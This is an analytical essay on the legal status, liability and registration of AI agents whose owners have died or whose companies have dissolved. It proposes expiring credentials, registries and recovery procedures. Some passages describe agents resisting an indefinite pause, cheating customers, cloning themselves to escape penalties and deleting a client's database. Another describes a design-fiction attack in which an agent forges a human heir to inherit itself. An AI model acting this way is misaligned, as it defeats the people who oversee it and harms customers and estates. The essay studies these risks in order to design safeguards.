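The most common objection in legislatures is that personhood would move responsibility from people to machines. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the sponsor of an Ohio bill wants in effect to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma worried that companies would shift "accidents onto the AI". Some academics share the concern. Liebman cites former federal judge Katherine Forrest's point that AI personhood could shield people from liability for what they create, much as corporate personhood does now.

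The best reply is that a statute could make an agent liable for what it does without reducing the liability of its owner, vendor or developer. Similarly, an employee who carelessly crashes the company's van is liable alongside the company. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds that the law already has ways to hold several parties responsible for the same harm, so a ban on AI liability does not by itself make companies more accountable.

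This reply is right in principle, but it removes much of the commercial appeal of personhood, because businesses value separate legal entities mainly for limiting liability. If the owner remains fully liable, she has little reason to pay for her agent's incorporation. If she does not remain fully liable, the critics are correct. A middle course would limit the owner's liability only if she had backed the agent with enough money or insurance, somewhat as the Roman fund did.

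*The Phantom Agent* argues that the law does not need to make AI systems legal subjects. Courts routinely infer or impute intent, as when they decide what a corporation intended. They could treat an AI as a non-personal agent and attribute its conduct to human principals, using existing rules on agency, employers' liability, electronic contracting and companies. This approach seems a sounder starting point than personhood while a principal exists. It can also work for some principals who have died, through claims against their estates. It does not work when nobody can identify the principal.

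### Can an agent have something to lose?

Critics of AI trustees and of companies without humans have argued that penalties cannot deter software. The usual comparison with corporations, which respond to fines without being conscious, doesn't fully answer this objection. As AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) concedes, corporate fines ultimately work through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders.

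Its better argument is that an agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, and so has a reason to avoid losing them. A judge could, for example, bar an agent that had broken the law from using computing services. Leibo and colleagues cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein for the related point that an AI with no property has nothing to lose, so granting it property rights makes deterrence possible. But property also gives a dangerous agent the means to do more harm. AI Frontiers accepts that an AI could use legal rights to accumulate wealth or political power, though it notes that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without them.

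The risk of losing a good reputation might also discourage an agent from misconduct under certain conditions, even if it has no property. Wulf Kaal, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, considers this idea in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026).

For example, suppose customers pay an agent with a good record $200 a week more than they pay a newcomer. If the agent expects to work for another 50 weeks, its record is worth $10,000. Now suppose it could make $6,000 by cheating a customer, with an 80% chance of being caught and losing its record. Cheating would cost it $8,000 on average, so an agent that cared only about money would stay honest. But if there is also a 40% chance that someone will wrongly wipe its record whatever it does, the record is worth only $6,000. Cheating would then cost $4,800 on average,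 so the agent would gain by it.

Kaal reaches the same conclusion in general terms. Wrongly destroying the record, whether by mistake or by the decision of someone who benefits, weakens the incentive and can eliminate it, so he thinks it matters who can prevent this. He also argues that an agent may do better by accepting a temporary pause than by resisting it, provided the agent keeps its record and whatever it needs to resume. If the pause is indefinite, the incentive to accept it weakens and can reverse.

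Both conditions are hard to meet after a principal's death. If a marketplace deletes an agent's record by mistake, a dead owner cannot complain, and her executor may not know that the record exists. The executor should first pause the agent, but the pause could easily become permanent because the family may later decide to shut the agent down. Kaal's reasoning suggests that an agent would have the most to gain from resisting at this point. If so, the pause should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

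An AI agent may also be able to evade penalties by cloning itself and getting new credentials, whereas a person cannot easily acquire a new face and new acquaintances. Leibo and colleagues compare such an agent to a "phoenix company", a business that leaves its debts in an old company and restarts under a new name. They propose making identities hard to replace, for instance by requiring a substantial deposit for each one. They also point out that penalties have uses besides deterrence, such as taking a faulty agent out of service.

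There is little evidence yet on whether legal penalties change how AI agents behave. According to AI Frontiers, much more work is needed, and companies run by AI agents may provide some of it. For now, a victim should value a penalty mainly for bringing in money or stopping the agent.

### What lawmakers have done

The European Parliament took up the idea first, in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a long-term legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, under which they would have to make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter against it the following year, and the Commission never proposed it. A group of experts advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that such a status was unnecessary, since people or existing legal entities could bear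 the liability. By October 2020 the Parliament agreed. The EU has instead extended manufacturers' liability to software.

Some American states have gone further and passed laws against AI personhood. AI Frontiers counted 12 states with such bills since 2022 and four that had enacted them by September 2026: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. It describes all four laws as bans, but their wording differs in ways that could matter.

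Idaho and Utah prohibit AI personhood outright. Idaho's law provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", along with nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to an AI or recognising it in one. This would stop a Utah judge from treating an agent as a defendant, even if the agent had a lot of money in its wallet.

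North Dakota's bill began as a ban that covered even corporations. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code, Liebman explains. Tennessee's law also defines "person" for the state's code, and excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and machines, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2025). The law firm Orrick dates the law to 23 April 2026. Such definitions settle what existing statutes mean, but do not prevent the legislature from creating a separate status for AI agents in a later statute.

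Other proposals have made less progress. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. Ohio's bill would prevent AI systems from owning property or bearing liability and would hold their users liable instead, according to the state's official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026. If the user had died, the claim would presumably be against the estate, so at least some victims would still have someone to sue.

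The bans have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. Their main purpose is to stop judges from recognising personhood case by case. A later legislature can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far when it argues that they close the question permanently because none has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. But a ten-year limit of the kind it suggests would at least ensure that the question was reconsidered. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which campaigns for animals' legal rights, filed a constitutional challenge to Utah's law in January 2025, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

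The state bans on AI personhood also leave open whether an AI agent could control a company, which is itself a legal person. Idaho's law expressly preserves the legal status of corporations and other business entities, and AI Frontiers notes that the state bans do not address whether a company can be run by something that is not a person. A claim against the agent itself, modelled on the arrest of ships, might also survive the bans, because American courts already hear cases against property, such as money the government wants to confiscate, without treating the property as a person.

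England has neither adopted nor ruled out legal personality for AI. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the idea in its discussion paper *AI and the Law*. The commission was concerned about liability gaps, in which an AI system causes harm and no person is liable. It presented legal personality as a potentially radical option, thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify it, and made no recommendation.

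### A defendant with nothing?

Suppose an agent does $30,000 of damage to a stranger's property a month after its owner's death. Its wallet contains $10,000, the rest of her estate is worth $40,000, and there are no other debts. How much the stranger can recover depends on whether the owner was careless when she set the agent up, and on what kind of personhood, if any, the law has given the agent. The table assumes that an agent with personhood would be liable for the damage without proof that a human was careless.

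| Legal position | Stranger receives if the owner was careless | Stranger receives if she was not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not a person, and its wallet belongs to the estate | $30,000 | Nothing |
| The agent owns the wallet and is the only one liable | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The agent owns the wallet and is liable alongside the estate | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| As above, but the wallet is empty | $30,000 | Nothing |
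| As above, with an empty wallet and $25,000 of insurance | $30,000 | $25,000 |

Personhood leaves the stranger worse off if it replaces the estate's liability and the owner was careless. If it adds to that liability, it helps only when nobody else is liable and the agent has money or insurance. Even then, the $10,000 in the wallet would otherwise have gone to the owner's heirs, or to her creditors if she had any. Requiring her to set the money aside publicly while she was alive would be fairer, because her lenders would have known they could not count on it.

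Insurance makes the largest difference when the owner was not at fault, and it does not require the agent to be a legal person. A car is not a legal person, but compulsory car insurance often pays people injured in a crash, even when the driver dies. Lawmakers could require a similar policy for agents that can spend money or change other people's computer systems, and let victims claim directly from the insurer.

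Supporters of personhood can reply that an insurance policy has to be renewed, and a dead owner's policy may lapse when her bank blocks her card. An agent that owned its money could pay its own premiums for as long as it kept running. A company or a purpose trust could also pay them, under rules that courts already understand, and a trust would have a trustee who could switch the agent off.

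## Registering agents and making their authority expire

Compulsory insurance would compensate some victims of an unsupervised agent, but it would not stop the agent. An agent registry could help stop it. The registry would tie each agent's identifier to a legal person who answers for it, and the agent's authority to deal with other people would expire unless that person renewed it. A dead owner could not renew it, so her agent would lose its authority even if nobody else knew the agent existed.

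### From identifiers to delegated authority

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system should have an identifier linked to information about it. An investigator could then find out whom to contact if the system malfunctioned. But an identifier shows which system acted without showing what its user had allowed it to do.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem by extending the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. In this design, an agent presents three digital tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records what the user has delegated to it. A service can then distinguish the user's agent from the user.

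Technical guidance now often calls the goal "traceable identity", meaning that people can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Organisations still have to decide for themselves whether an agent's credential should expire, be transferred or need fresh approval when the agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) for the country's industry department. They explain why a general identity system for agents is hard to build. Somebody can issue and withdraw identities within one company or trading platform, but nobody can do so across the open internet. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to identify anyone else's, and an agent on its owner's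 computer has no comparable issuer. They mention agents that have outlived their principals, but leave the question of legal personhood for such agents to legal scholars and lawmakers.

### Four steps and one entry

No existing registry works exactly as follows, but the main proposals have enough in common to show how the café's agent might pass through one:

1. **Registration.** The owner proves her identity to the registrar, who creates an entry for the agent and issues a credential, a digitally signed file that the agent presents when it deals with others.
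2. **Checking.** When an order arrives, the wholesaler's computer checks that the signature is genuine, the credential is still in date, the order is within its limits and the registry shows no revocation.
3. **Renewal.** Before the credential expires, the owner confirms that she still answers for the agent, and the registrar issues a new one.
4. **Revocation.** The owner, or someone else with the legal power to do so, cancels the credential early. The registrar records this and tells the businesses that rely on it.

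The entry might look like this:

| Item | The café's entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number for this agent | Anyone |
| Responsible person | The owner, with her verified identity | The registrar, and others when the law allows |
| Authority | Coffee beans, up to $2,000 a week | Businesses the agent deals with |
| Expiry date | Seven days after the last renewal | Businesses the agent deals with |
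| Status | Active, suspended or revoked | Anyone |
| Emergency contact | The owner's daughter | The registrar |

The emergency contact is especially useful after a death. If the owner misses a renewal, the registrar can ask the contact, such as her daughter, what has happened, long before a court appoints anyone to manage the estate.

### When the owner stops renewing

Suppose the owner last renewed the credential two days before she died, so it expires on the fifth day after her death. The $1,200 order on the third day passes every check, and the wholesaler ships the beans. By the twelfth day the credential has expired, so the wholesaler's computer rejects the $1,500 order. Without the registry, the warehouse filled that order even though the daughter had told the wholesaler about the death three days earlier.

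An expiry date also avoids having to decide what software knows. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, much depends on notice of the death, and it is difficult to say when an AI agent has notice. But the wholesaler can easily read a date. After the fifth day, it could hardly argue that it reasonably believed the agent still had authority. Until then, the credential is good evidence that the owner had led others to rely on the agent, so a court that applied the Restatement by analogy would have a stronger reason to make her estate pay the wholesaler the $1,200.

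The daughter could try to end the credential sooner, but she has no legal power over the estate. The registrar could let anyone with the principal's death certificate suspend an agent, but let only the executor revoke its credential or transfer its entry. A registry that used national identity numbers could also check them against official death records and automatically suspend the agents of people who had died.

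The end of a company should be easier to detect, because a public register already records it. The agent of a dissolved Delaware corporation would need a narrower credential that let it sell the remaining stock but not buy more. A DAO with no legal form could not register an agent unless a person or company agreed to answer for it.

Expiry can cut off a dead owner's agent only if a human has to renew its credential. Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer of agent identities with Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. Let's Encrypt is a good model for keeping costs low but a poor one for detecting a death, because web servers typically renew these certificates automatically. A dead person's website can keep presenting valid ones for as long as the server runs. If the café's agent could renew its own credential every week, the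 seven-day limit would not stop it after the owner died. As with an inactivity switch, renewal should require the owner's fingerprint or something else that the agent cannot supply.

### Seven days or a year?

Suppose an agent spends $500 a day, and every business it deals with checks its credential. If its owner dies just after renewing the credential, the agent can spend $3,500 before a seven-day credential expires, or $182,500 before a one-year credential does. In general, an agent that spends *s* a day and has a credential lasting *L* days can spend at most *s* × *L* after its owner dies. If the death is equally likely at any point between renewals, the agent will spend half that on average.

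| Credential lasts | Renewals a year | Most the agent can spend after the death | Average | Most it can spend if someone revokes the credential after 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | $500 | $250 | $500 |
| 7 days | 52 | $3,500 | $1,750 | $3,500 |
| 30 days | 12 | $15,000 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| 90 days | 4 | $45,000 | $22,500 | $10,000 |
| 365 days | 1 | $182,500 | $91,250 | $10,000 |

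Revoking a credential promptly removes much of the advantage of giving it a short lifetime, but someone has to know about the agent and report the death, and the news must reach every business that might accept the credential. Reid and colleagues point out that decentralised systems have no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid. Such systems use short-lived credentials instead, which work poorly for long-running agents.

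If an agent's authority expires quickly, living owners will sometimes miss a renewal and stop their agents by accident. Someone who forgets one renewal in a hundred would do this about once every two years if renewals were weekly, and about once a century if they were yearly. An owner in hospital might miss several in a row. As with a pause built in by the vendor, the harm would be smaller if a missed renewal blocked only new purchases.

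Weekly renewal is more useful when nobody else would stop the agent after its owner dies. This example assumes that the owner has a 1 in 500 chance of dying this year and that everything the agent buys after her death is wasted. If nobody else would stop the agent, moving from yearly to weekly renewal saves an average of $179 a year, or about $3.50 for each extra confirmation. If her family would revoke the credential after 20 days, each extra confirmation saves only about 31 cents. Monthly renewal is probably enough for an agent that buys coffee beans. An agent that trades with someone's savings needs a much shorter limit.

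A fast agent can do great damage even in seven days, so the credential also needs a spending limit that applies across all sellers. If five suppliers each allow $500 a day without knowing about the others, the agent can spend $2,500 a day. Expiry also does not cancel a one-year lease that the agent signed on the sixth day.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The most detailed design for such a system is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which the lawyer Natasha Blycha and six co-authors set out in *Law at the Speed of AI* in November 2026. Its registry accepts an agent only if an identified legal person is responsible for it. It does not allow "ambiguous ownership", so nobody could register an agent set up to act on its own behalf. The responsible person also signs a machine-readable mandate that states what the agent may do, when it must ask a human and how to shut it down.

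Separate software, called the legal interlock, checks each significant act against the mandate before the agent carries it out. It can allow the act, refuse it, refer it to a person or pass it to the central system that holds the agent's current legal status. Other businesses in the scheme run their own checks and refuse agents that are unregistered or have expired credentials.

The mandate can also require the agent to "call home" (contact the central system) at set intervals. In one example, an agent buying cinema tickets has to call five times every 24 hours to ask how many to buy, and must buy none if nobody answers. An agent that misses too many calls loses its authority. This could detect an owner's death quickly, but only if a person has to answer. If another computer can supply the instructions, the calls show only that the computer is working. The requirement is also optional, and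 the people who most need it may not choose it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that revoking a credential ends an agent's actual authority but not necessarily its apparent authority. Businesses in the scheme can agree by contract that an entry in the registry counts as notice to all of them, but binding anyone else would require legislation. A business that does not receive the revocation will still stop accepting the credential when it expires, so the expiry date limits how long a revoked credential can work.

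Blycha and her co-authors are too optimistic about agents whose owner has died or dissolved. They argue that if agents must register before they can trade, an agent with no responsible person cannot enter the lawful economy, and "the question of who answers for it does not arise". But the café's agent had a responsible person when it registered. It keeps its authority until the credential expires, and somebody must still pay for what it does until then.

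They are more candid about the design's limits. A badly drafted mandate can do more harm than good. Copies and helpers that an agent creates outside the system have no credential, so the system can only refuse to deal with them. A determined operator can stay outside the system, and the benefits depend on how many others join. Parts of the technical specification are unfinished, and the results of a supercomputer simulation comparing harms with and without the architecture have yet to appear.

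A credential that expires limits future harm but does not compensate people already harmed. Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc.* (2026), which *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises, addresses this by requiring a surety bond at the highest of three levels of registration. The bond guarantees payment up to a fixed amount. If it remained in force after the owner's death, a victim could claim on it without waiting for the estate.

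### An heir for every agent

Letting a credential expire is a poor solution if the agent is valuable and somebody wants to keep it. The Agent Inheritance Protocol, which Hu and Fangting published in August 2026, takes the opposite approach and gives the agent a new owner. It is a work of design fiction, which explores a possible future by creating a realistic object from it. The object in this case is a draft technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 20 February 2035, on a website that imitates the real registry of such standards. Under the fictional rules, every agent on the blockchain must have a human owner or a community that governs it, and ownership passes on as follows:

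1. The owner names an heir, and can change the choice at any time.
2. When an official registry reports the owner's death, the heir has a limited period to claim the agent.
3. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner.
4. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons, a pool that a community manages. This resembles the English rule that ownerless property goes to the Crown.

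Hu and Fangting tested the idea by designing rules and then trying to defeat them, with help from AI language models. Their first attacks faked reports of death or suppressed true ones, and they responded by requiring more witnesses and longer waiting periods. Each remedy brought back an institution, such as a notary or a court, that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

The last attack is the most original, because the agent follows every rule. It sets up an empty DAO as its supposed community, buys identity credentials on the grey market and hires people to pass the biometric checks. It uses these to create a synthetic heir, a human who exists only on paper. When the real owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself, and the registry shows a verified human owner. Better identity checks would make this harder but would also make a convincing false identity more valuable. At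 the end of the game, the attackers can still defeat every rule.

Ordinary registries should take such an attack seriously, although a thought experiment cannot show how likely it is. An agent that could hire someone to pose as an heir could also hire someone to confirm a renewal. Checking the person's identity at a bank or government office, at least when an entry is transferred, would be safer than relying on an online check alone.

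The protocol is also risky without an attacker, because the agent keeps trading while the heirs and voters decide. Hu and Fangting do not specify the length of the claim period, but if it were 90 days, an agent spending $500 a day could spend $45,000 before anyone took charge. Suspending the agent first and letting the heir restart it would be safer. The voters may also be poor guardians, since the people most eager to vote may be those who want the agent's money.

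### Which copy is registered?

A registry entry is useful only if people can tell which agent it describes. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. An AI assistant offers to speed up its user's home internet, and the user accepts. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, some of which soon cease to exist. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. It is unclear which system was responsible, or even how many agents there were.

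Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which links each action to a human principal, from thick identity, which separates one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with consistent goals. Courts need thin identity to hold people liable, and would need thick identity to penalise the agent itself, because a penalty on the wrong system deters nothing. After a principal's death, thin identity matters more to most victims, since they can use it to find an estate with money.

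The proposed solution to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. The owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other systems. An act counts as the company's only if it carries the certificate, so a court could ask whose certificate authorised the act instead of counting copies. Arbel and colleagues also predict that the AI managers would guard their certificates, since a careless one could lose the money and computing power it needs for its goals. The prediction rests on economic theory, and nobody has tested it on real A-corps.

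If an A-corp's only owner died, her shares would pass to her estate and the company would continue, so creditors would still have someone to sue. This is an advantage over an agent registered in her own name. But the AI manager would still hold the certificate and could keep trading before the executor had heard of the company. The certificate should therefore expire unless a living owner renews it.

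Copies can also multiply the spending limit. If the café's agent made seventeen copies and each received its own allowance of $500 a day, the eighteen agents could spend $63,000 in a week instead of $3,500. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture requires a separate entry for each copy, linked to the original, and lets the owner set a limit for the whole group. Revoking the original's credential then cancels every credential derived from it.

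### Privacy and cost

A public list of people and their agents would reveal much about their businesses and private lives. The registry in *Law at the Speed of AI* therefore contains no names, prices or contract terms, and the public can search it by agent but not by person. The registrar knows who is behind each entry and discloses their identity when the law requires it. This protects owners' privacy, but a victim may need a court order to learn whom to sue.

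Expiring credentials create another privacy problem because each renewal shows that a person was alive and active on a given day. The registrar could reduce this risk by keeping only the latest renewal date. The public status should read "suspended" and give no reason, since a list of agents whose owners had just died would be useful to thieves.

Checking a person's identity costs more than issuing a website certificate, which only requires proof that the applicant controls the web address. Reid and colleagues find that no single organisation has both the standing and the funding to issue identities for all agents, and suggest that a standards body with government support may be best suited to do it. Governments could also accredit private registries and use the digital identity systems many countries already have.

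Lawmakers could spare people with simple agents by exempting any agent that cannot spend money or change other people's systems. An exemption for agents that spend little would need to be based on the combined spending of all of a person's agents. Otherwise, someone could avoid a $50 monthly threshold by running a hundred agents that spend $49 each.

### What governments require

No government appears to require the owner of an ordinary AI purchasing agent to register it and regularly confirm that she is still responsible for it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, no national digital identity system yet covers AI agents.

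The closest binding rule is in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and each system in a database before putting it on the market. Most AI agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories. The database also identifies the provider, not each user, so a customer's death would not change the entry.

Several other governments are considering broader rules. Vietnam's National Assembly received a draft law in October 2026 that would give software an electronic identity and let the authorities link it to an owner or lawful manager. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents. Singapore is studying whether it needs a national registry and whether the internet's domain name system could help track agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China has called for a central platform to record each agent's developer, declared capabilities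 and compliance certificates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards are generally voluntary, has started work on how to identify agents and check their authority, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.

### Agents that never register

Many agents would stay outside a voluntary registry. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per known person. This ratio shows how easily agent identities multiply when nobody has to vouch for them, though it does not show that any of the agents were ownerless, since one person can legitimately run dozens.

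Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption of A-corps will not be enough, and they favour legal mandates. Businesses can also push owners to register their agents by refusing to deal with unregistered ones, which is how the "digital collar" proposed by Boddy and colleagues would work. Some banks already block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. A recognised credential would give those banks a reason to admit some agents, which would encourage owners to register.

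An unregistered agent can pass as a person. The agent that deleted a former client's database, fourteen months after its company dissolved, needed only an old password to log in. If the client's system had also required a current agent credential, it would have blocked the login only if it had recognised that the user was software. Reid and colleagues note that agents can use websites meant for humans without declaring themselves, and that capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles designed to keep them out.

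Registries can also fill up with entries that don't lead to a working agent, as Xiong, Li and colleagues found on three blockchains. Requiring regular renewal would clear out these entries, because nobody would bother to renew the entry for an agent that had stopped running.

When a registration law takes effect, some agents will already have lost their principals and will have nobody to register them. Lawmakers could set a deadline, after which banks and hosts would report any agent still active without a registered owner. That would at least produce a list of agents to investigate.

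## Finding, stopping and collecting from an agent nobody supervises

Suppose a man runs an AI agent that buys cameras with his debit card and resells them through an online marketplace. Buyers pay in USDC, a cryptocurrency that Circle issues and redeems for a dollar a coin. The man dies on 1 March. Three weeks later his bank blocks the card, so the agent can no longer buy cameras, but it keeps selling them. On 10 April a photographer pays it $6,000 for a camera that never arrives.

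Whether or not the sale bound the man's estate, the estate probably can't keep the buyer's money. To get it back, she has to learn that the owner is dead, identify him, serve legal papers on someone, stop the agent and collect. She may have to take these steps in a different order, and ideally someone would freeze the wallet first.

### Learning that the owner is gone

In the United States, state offices register deaths and send the records to the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays more for faster reports. According to *Social Security Death Data* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, SSA pays a state $9.08 for a record that arrives within six business days of the death and $1.87 for one that takes more than 120. Until December 2023, it paid one cent for each of the slowest records.

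The SSA shares its full death file with federal agencies, but the public version leaves out the states' records. When the Treasury's payment-checking system switched to the full file, it found 174% more matches in 2024, although searches rose by less than 10%. A marketplace or cloud company that relies on the public version probably misses many deaths.

The records also contain mistakes. The SSA Office of Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) reports that 12,504 (0.22%) of the 5.6 million deaths SSA posted in 2025 were wrong. Such an error can get a living person's bank account closed or tax refund delayed. If one person in ten had an AI agent and every platform acted on these records, about 1,250 living owners a year would lose their agents by mistake. Those mistakes are tolerable if the platform only pauses the agent, but not if it deletes the account.

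A company's dissolution is easier to discover than a person's death. In England, anyone can check a company's status for free and sign up for email alerts when it changes. But a cloud company that receives its monthly fee has little reason to look for dead or dissolved customers, much less than an organisation that loses its own money after a death.

### How the US government recovers payments made after a death

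Federal pensions and benefits are automatic payments that can continue after the recipient has died. The government recovers them through a process called reclamation, which rests on a federal statute, 31 U.S.C. § 3720, and detailed regulations. Banks agree to these rules whenever they accept a benefit payment. U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Reclamations*, a guide for banks, describes the process:

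1. The agency that paid the benefit has 120 days from learning of the death to begin.
2. The Treasury sends the bank a notice. The bank has up to one business day to check the balance and prevent further withdrawals where its contract with the customer allows, and 60 days to reply.
3. A bank that knew of the death, or would have known if it had followed reasonable business practices, is liable for every payment it received after the death.
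4. A bank that did not know, and replies properly, hands over what is left in the account. The agency tries to collect the rest from whoever withdrew it. If that fails, the bank owes at most the payments that arrived within 45 days of the death.

Suppose four payments of $200 each arrive after a death, only the first within 45 days. The account still holds $300, and the agency collects $250 of the other $500 from the relative who withdrew it. The bank then pays $200 of the remaining $250, and the government loses $50.

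The government recovers a payment by debiting the bank's own account at the Federal Reserve. It cannot order the bank to take the money back from the customer's account, because the money, once credited, belongs to the estate or to a joint account holder. A credible report of the death from any source counts as notice, including a letter, a call from a funeral home or an employee's personal knowledge.

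The reclamation process works fairly reliably. The SSA Office of Inspector General's *Department of the Treasury Reclamations* (2026) sampled 100 of the 118,414 people to whom the SSA had sent payments after death between January 2017 and January 2025. The agency had begun reclamation in 95 cases. In the other five it failed to recover $49,922, and in three of those, employees had closed the computer alert without acting on it. The auditors estimated that the agency had failed to begin reclamation for 5,921 people in all.

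Recovery works less well for debts that beneficiaries already owed when they died. SSA Office of Inspector General's audit *SSA Has Opportunities to Potentially Recover an Estimated $106 Million in Overpayments* (2026) found that the SSA had broken its own recovery policies in nearly half of the sampled cases. Reclamation also covers only benefits paid to individuals, not salaries, tax refunds or payments to suppliers. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, paid more than $207 million for dead people in a single year, according to PBS's *Watchdog report finds Medicaid paid more than $207 million for dead people*.

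Stopping a payment is cheaper than recovering it. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals* reports that the department has screened more than 885 million payments and sent back about 4,900 (roughly one in 180,000), worth $99 million, for review before any money left. GAO estimates that the full death file produced $113.5 million in benefits in its first year, against costs of $4.6 million. Congress made the Treasury's access to the file permanent in February 2026.

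Reclamation settles what counts as notice of a death and who pays if nobody knew, both of which are still uncertain for AI agents. A legislature could write a similar rule for companies that process payments for agents. If the photographer had paid through such a company, her payment on the fortieth day would fall within the 45-day limit, and the company would owe her the $6,000 if she could not recover it elsewhere. That liability would give the company a reason to buy better death records.

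The main objection is that a pension ends at death by definition, whereas a sale by a dead person's agent may be valid and welcome. The rule should therefore cover only customers who paid and received nothing. It would not help the photographer, because she sent her coins directly to the agent's wallet without using a payment company.

### Identifying the owner

The photographer knows the seller's name on the marketplace and the address of its wallet. In the United States she can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the marketplace reveal who opened the account. An English court can order a company innocently mixed up in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. Either step could easily cost more than $6,000. A regulator can often demand the same records without a lawsuit, but is unlikely to do so for one missing camera.

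The wallet offers another way to identify the dead man. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a US federal appeals court decision, Willett (2024) explained that cryptocurrency addresses are pseudonymous, but anyone who matches one address to a person can also follow that person's other transactions. If the dead man ever moved money from the wallet to an exchange that had checked his passport, the exchange knows his name.

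A mixer can break this trail by pooling many people's coins and letting each person withdraw the same amount to a new address. The link between deposit and withdrawal is obvious if only one person puts in 100 coins and takes 100 out, but it is very hard to see when the pool has thousands of users.

If the account belongs to a company, an investigator also needs to know who owns or controls that company. The Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to report anyone who controlled them or owned at least a quarter of them, and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, had expected more than 30 million to do so. In 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, which made up most of that total. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, but need not name their American owners.

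This took a useful tool away from investigators, though not from the photographer, because private victims could never search the database. The database was also slow to reflect deaths. Under the original rules, a company had until 30 days after a dead owner's estate was settled to update its report, so the database could have listed a dead person as the owner for a year or more.

Other countries do not fill the gap, because few have public registers of beneficial owners. In ACAMS Today, Knobel notes that EU countries must let people form at least some private companies online. He would suspend remote formation until officials can reliably detect AI-made fakes.

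### Serving papers on someone

A lawsuit needs a defendant who can receive it. If the dead man has a personal representative, the photographer can serve that person. If nobody has applied for the job, the Uniform Probate Code lets a creditor seek the appointment of a representative once 45 days have passed since the death, which in her case is from 15 April. English court rules let a claimant sue "the personal representatives" of a dead person before any exist and ask the court to appoint someone to represent the estate.

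These procedures are sound but expensive for a small claim, and the estate pays its administrative costs before it pays the photographer. Few people would spend $3,000 to pursue $6,000 from an estate that might be empty. A state attorney general has a better reason to act if the agent has cheated 200 buyers out of $1.2 million.

When nobody knows who the owner is, courts have accepted unusual forms of service, such as the chat box and forum post in the Ooki DAO case. In *LCX v. John Does* (2022), a New York court let a cryptocurrency exchange serve unknown hackers by sending a digital token, with a link to the court papers, to the wallet that held the stolen money. This makes sense for a thief who watches the wallet, but if the owner is dead, only the software receives the token. The court can still enter a default judgment, but it should first require the claimant to search the death records,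 because an executor who never heard of the case could later ask the court to set the judgment aside.

### Stopping the agent through its suppliers

The photographer can do the most by complaining to the marketplace, which can remove the agent's listings within hours and wants to keep its customers' trust. The cloud company's and model provider's terms usually allow them to suspend the account too, but do not normally oblige them to act on a stranger's complaint. An agent with its own money may also move to another host or model.

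A partial block can backfire. The bank stopped the agent from buying cameras but not from selling them, so a working shop began cheating its customers. A bank that learns of a cardholder's death could reduce this danger by telling the businesses that regularly charge the card about it, though privacy rules may limit what the bank can disclose.

If a supplier refuses to act, a court can order it to. A federal injunction in the United States binds the defendant, the defendant's agents and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps to break it. A host that only keeps renting out a machine can argue that it is not helping, so a careful claimant asks for an order against the host itself. In England, the Supreme Court held in *Cartier v British Telecommunications* (2018) that the claimant should ordinarily pay an innocent internet provider's costs of complying with such an order, which would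 add to the photographer's expenses.

The coins should be frozen before the machine is shut down. If the only copy of the wallet's private key is in the agent's memory, ending the process may put the money permanently out of reach.

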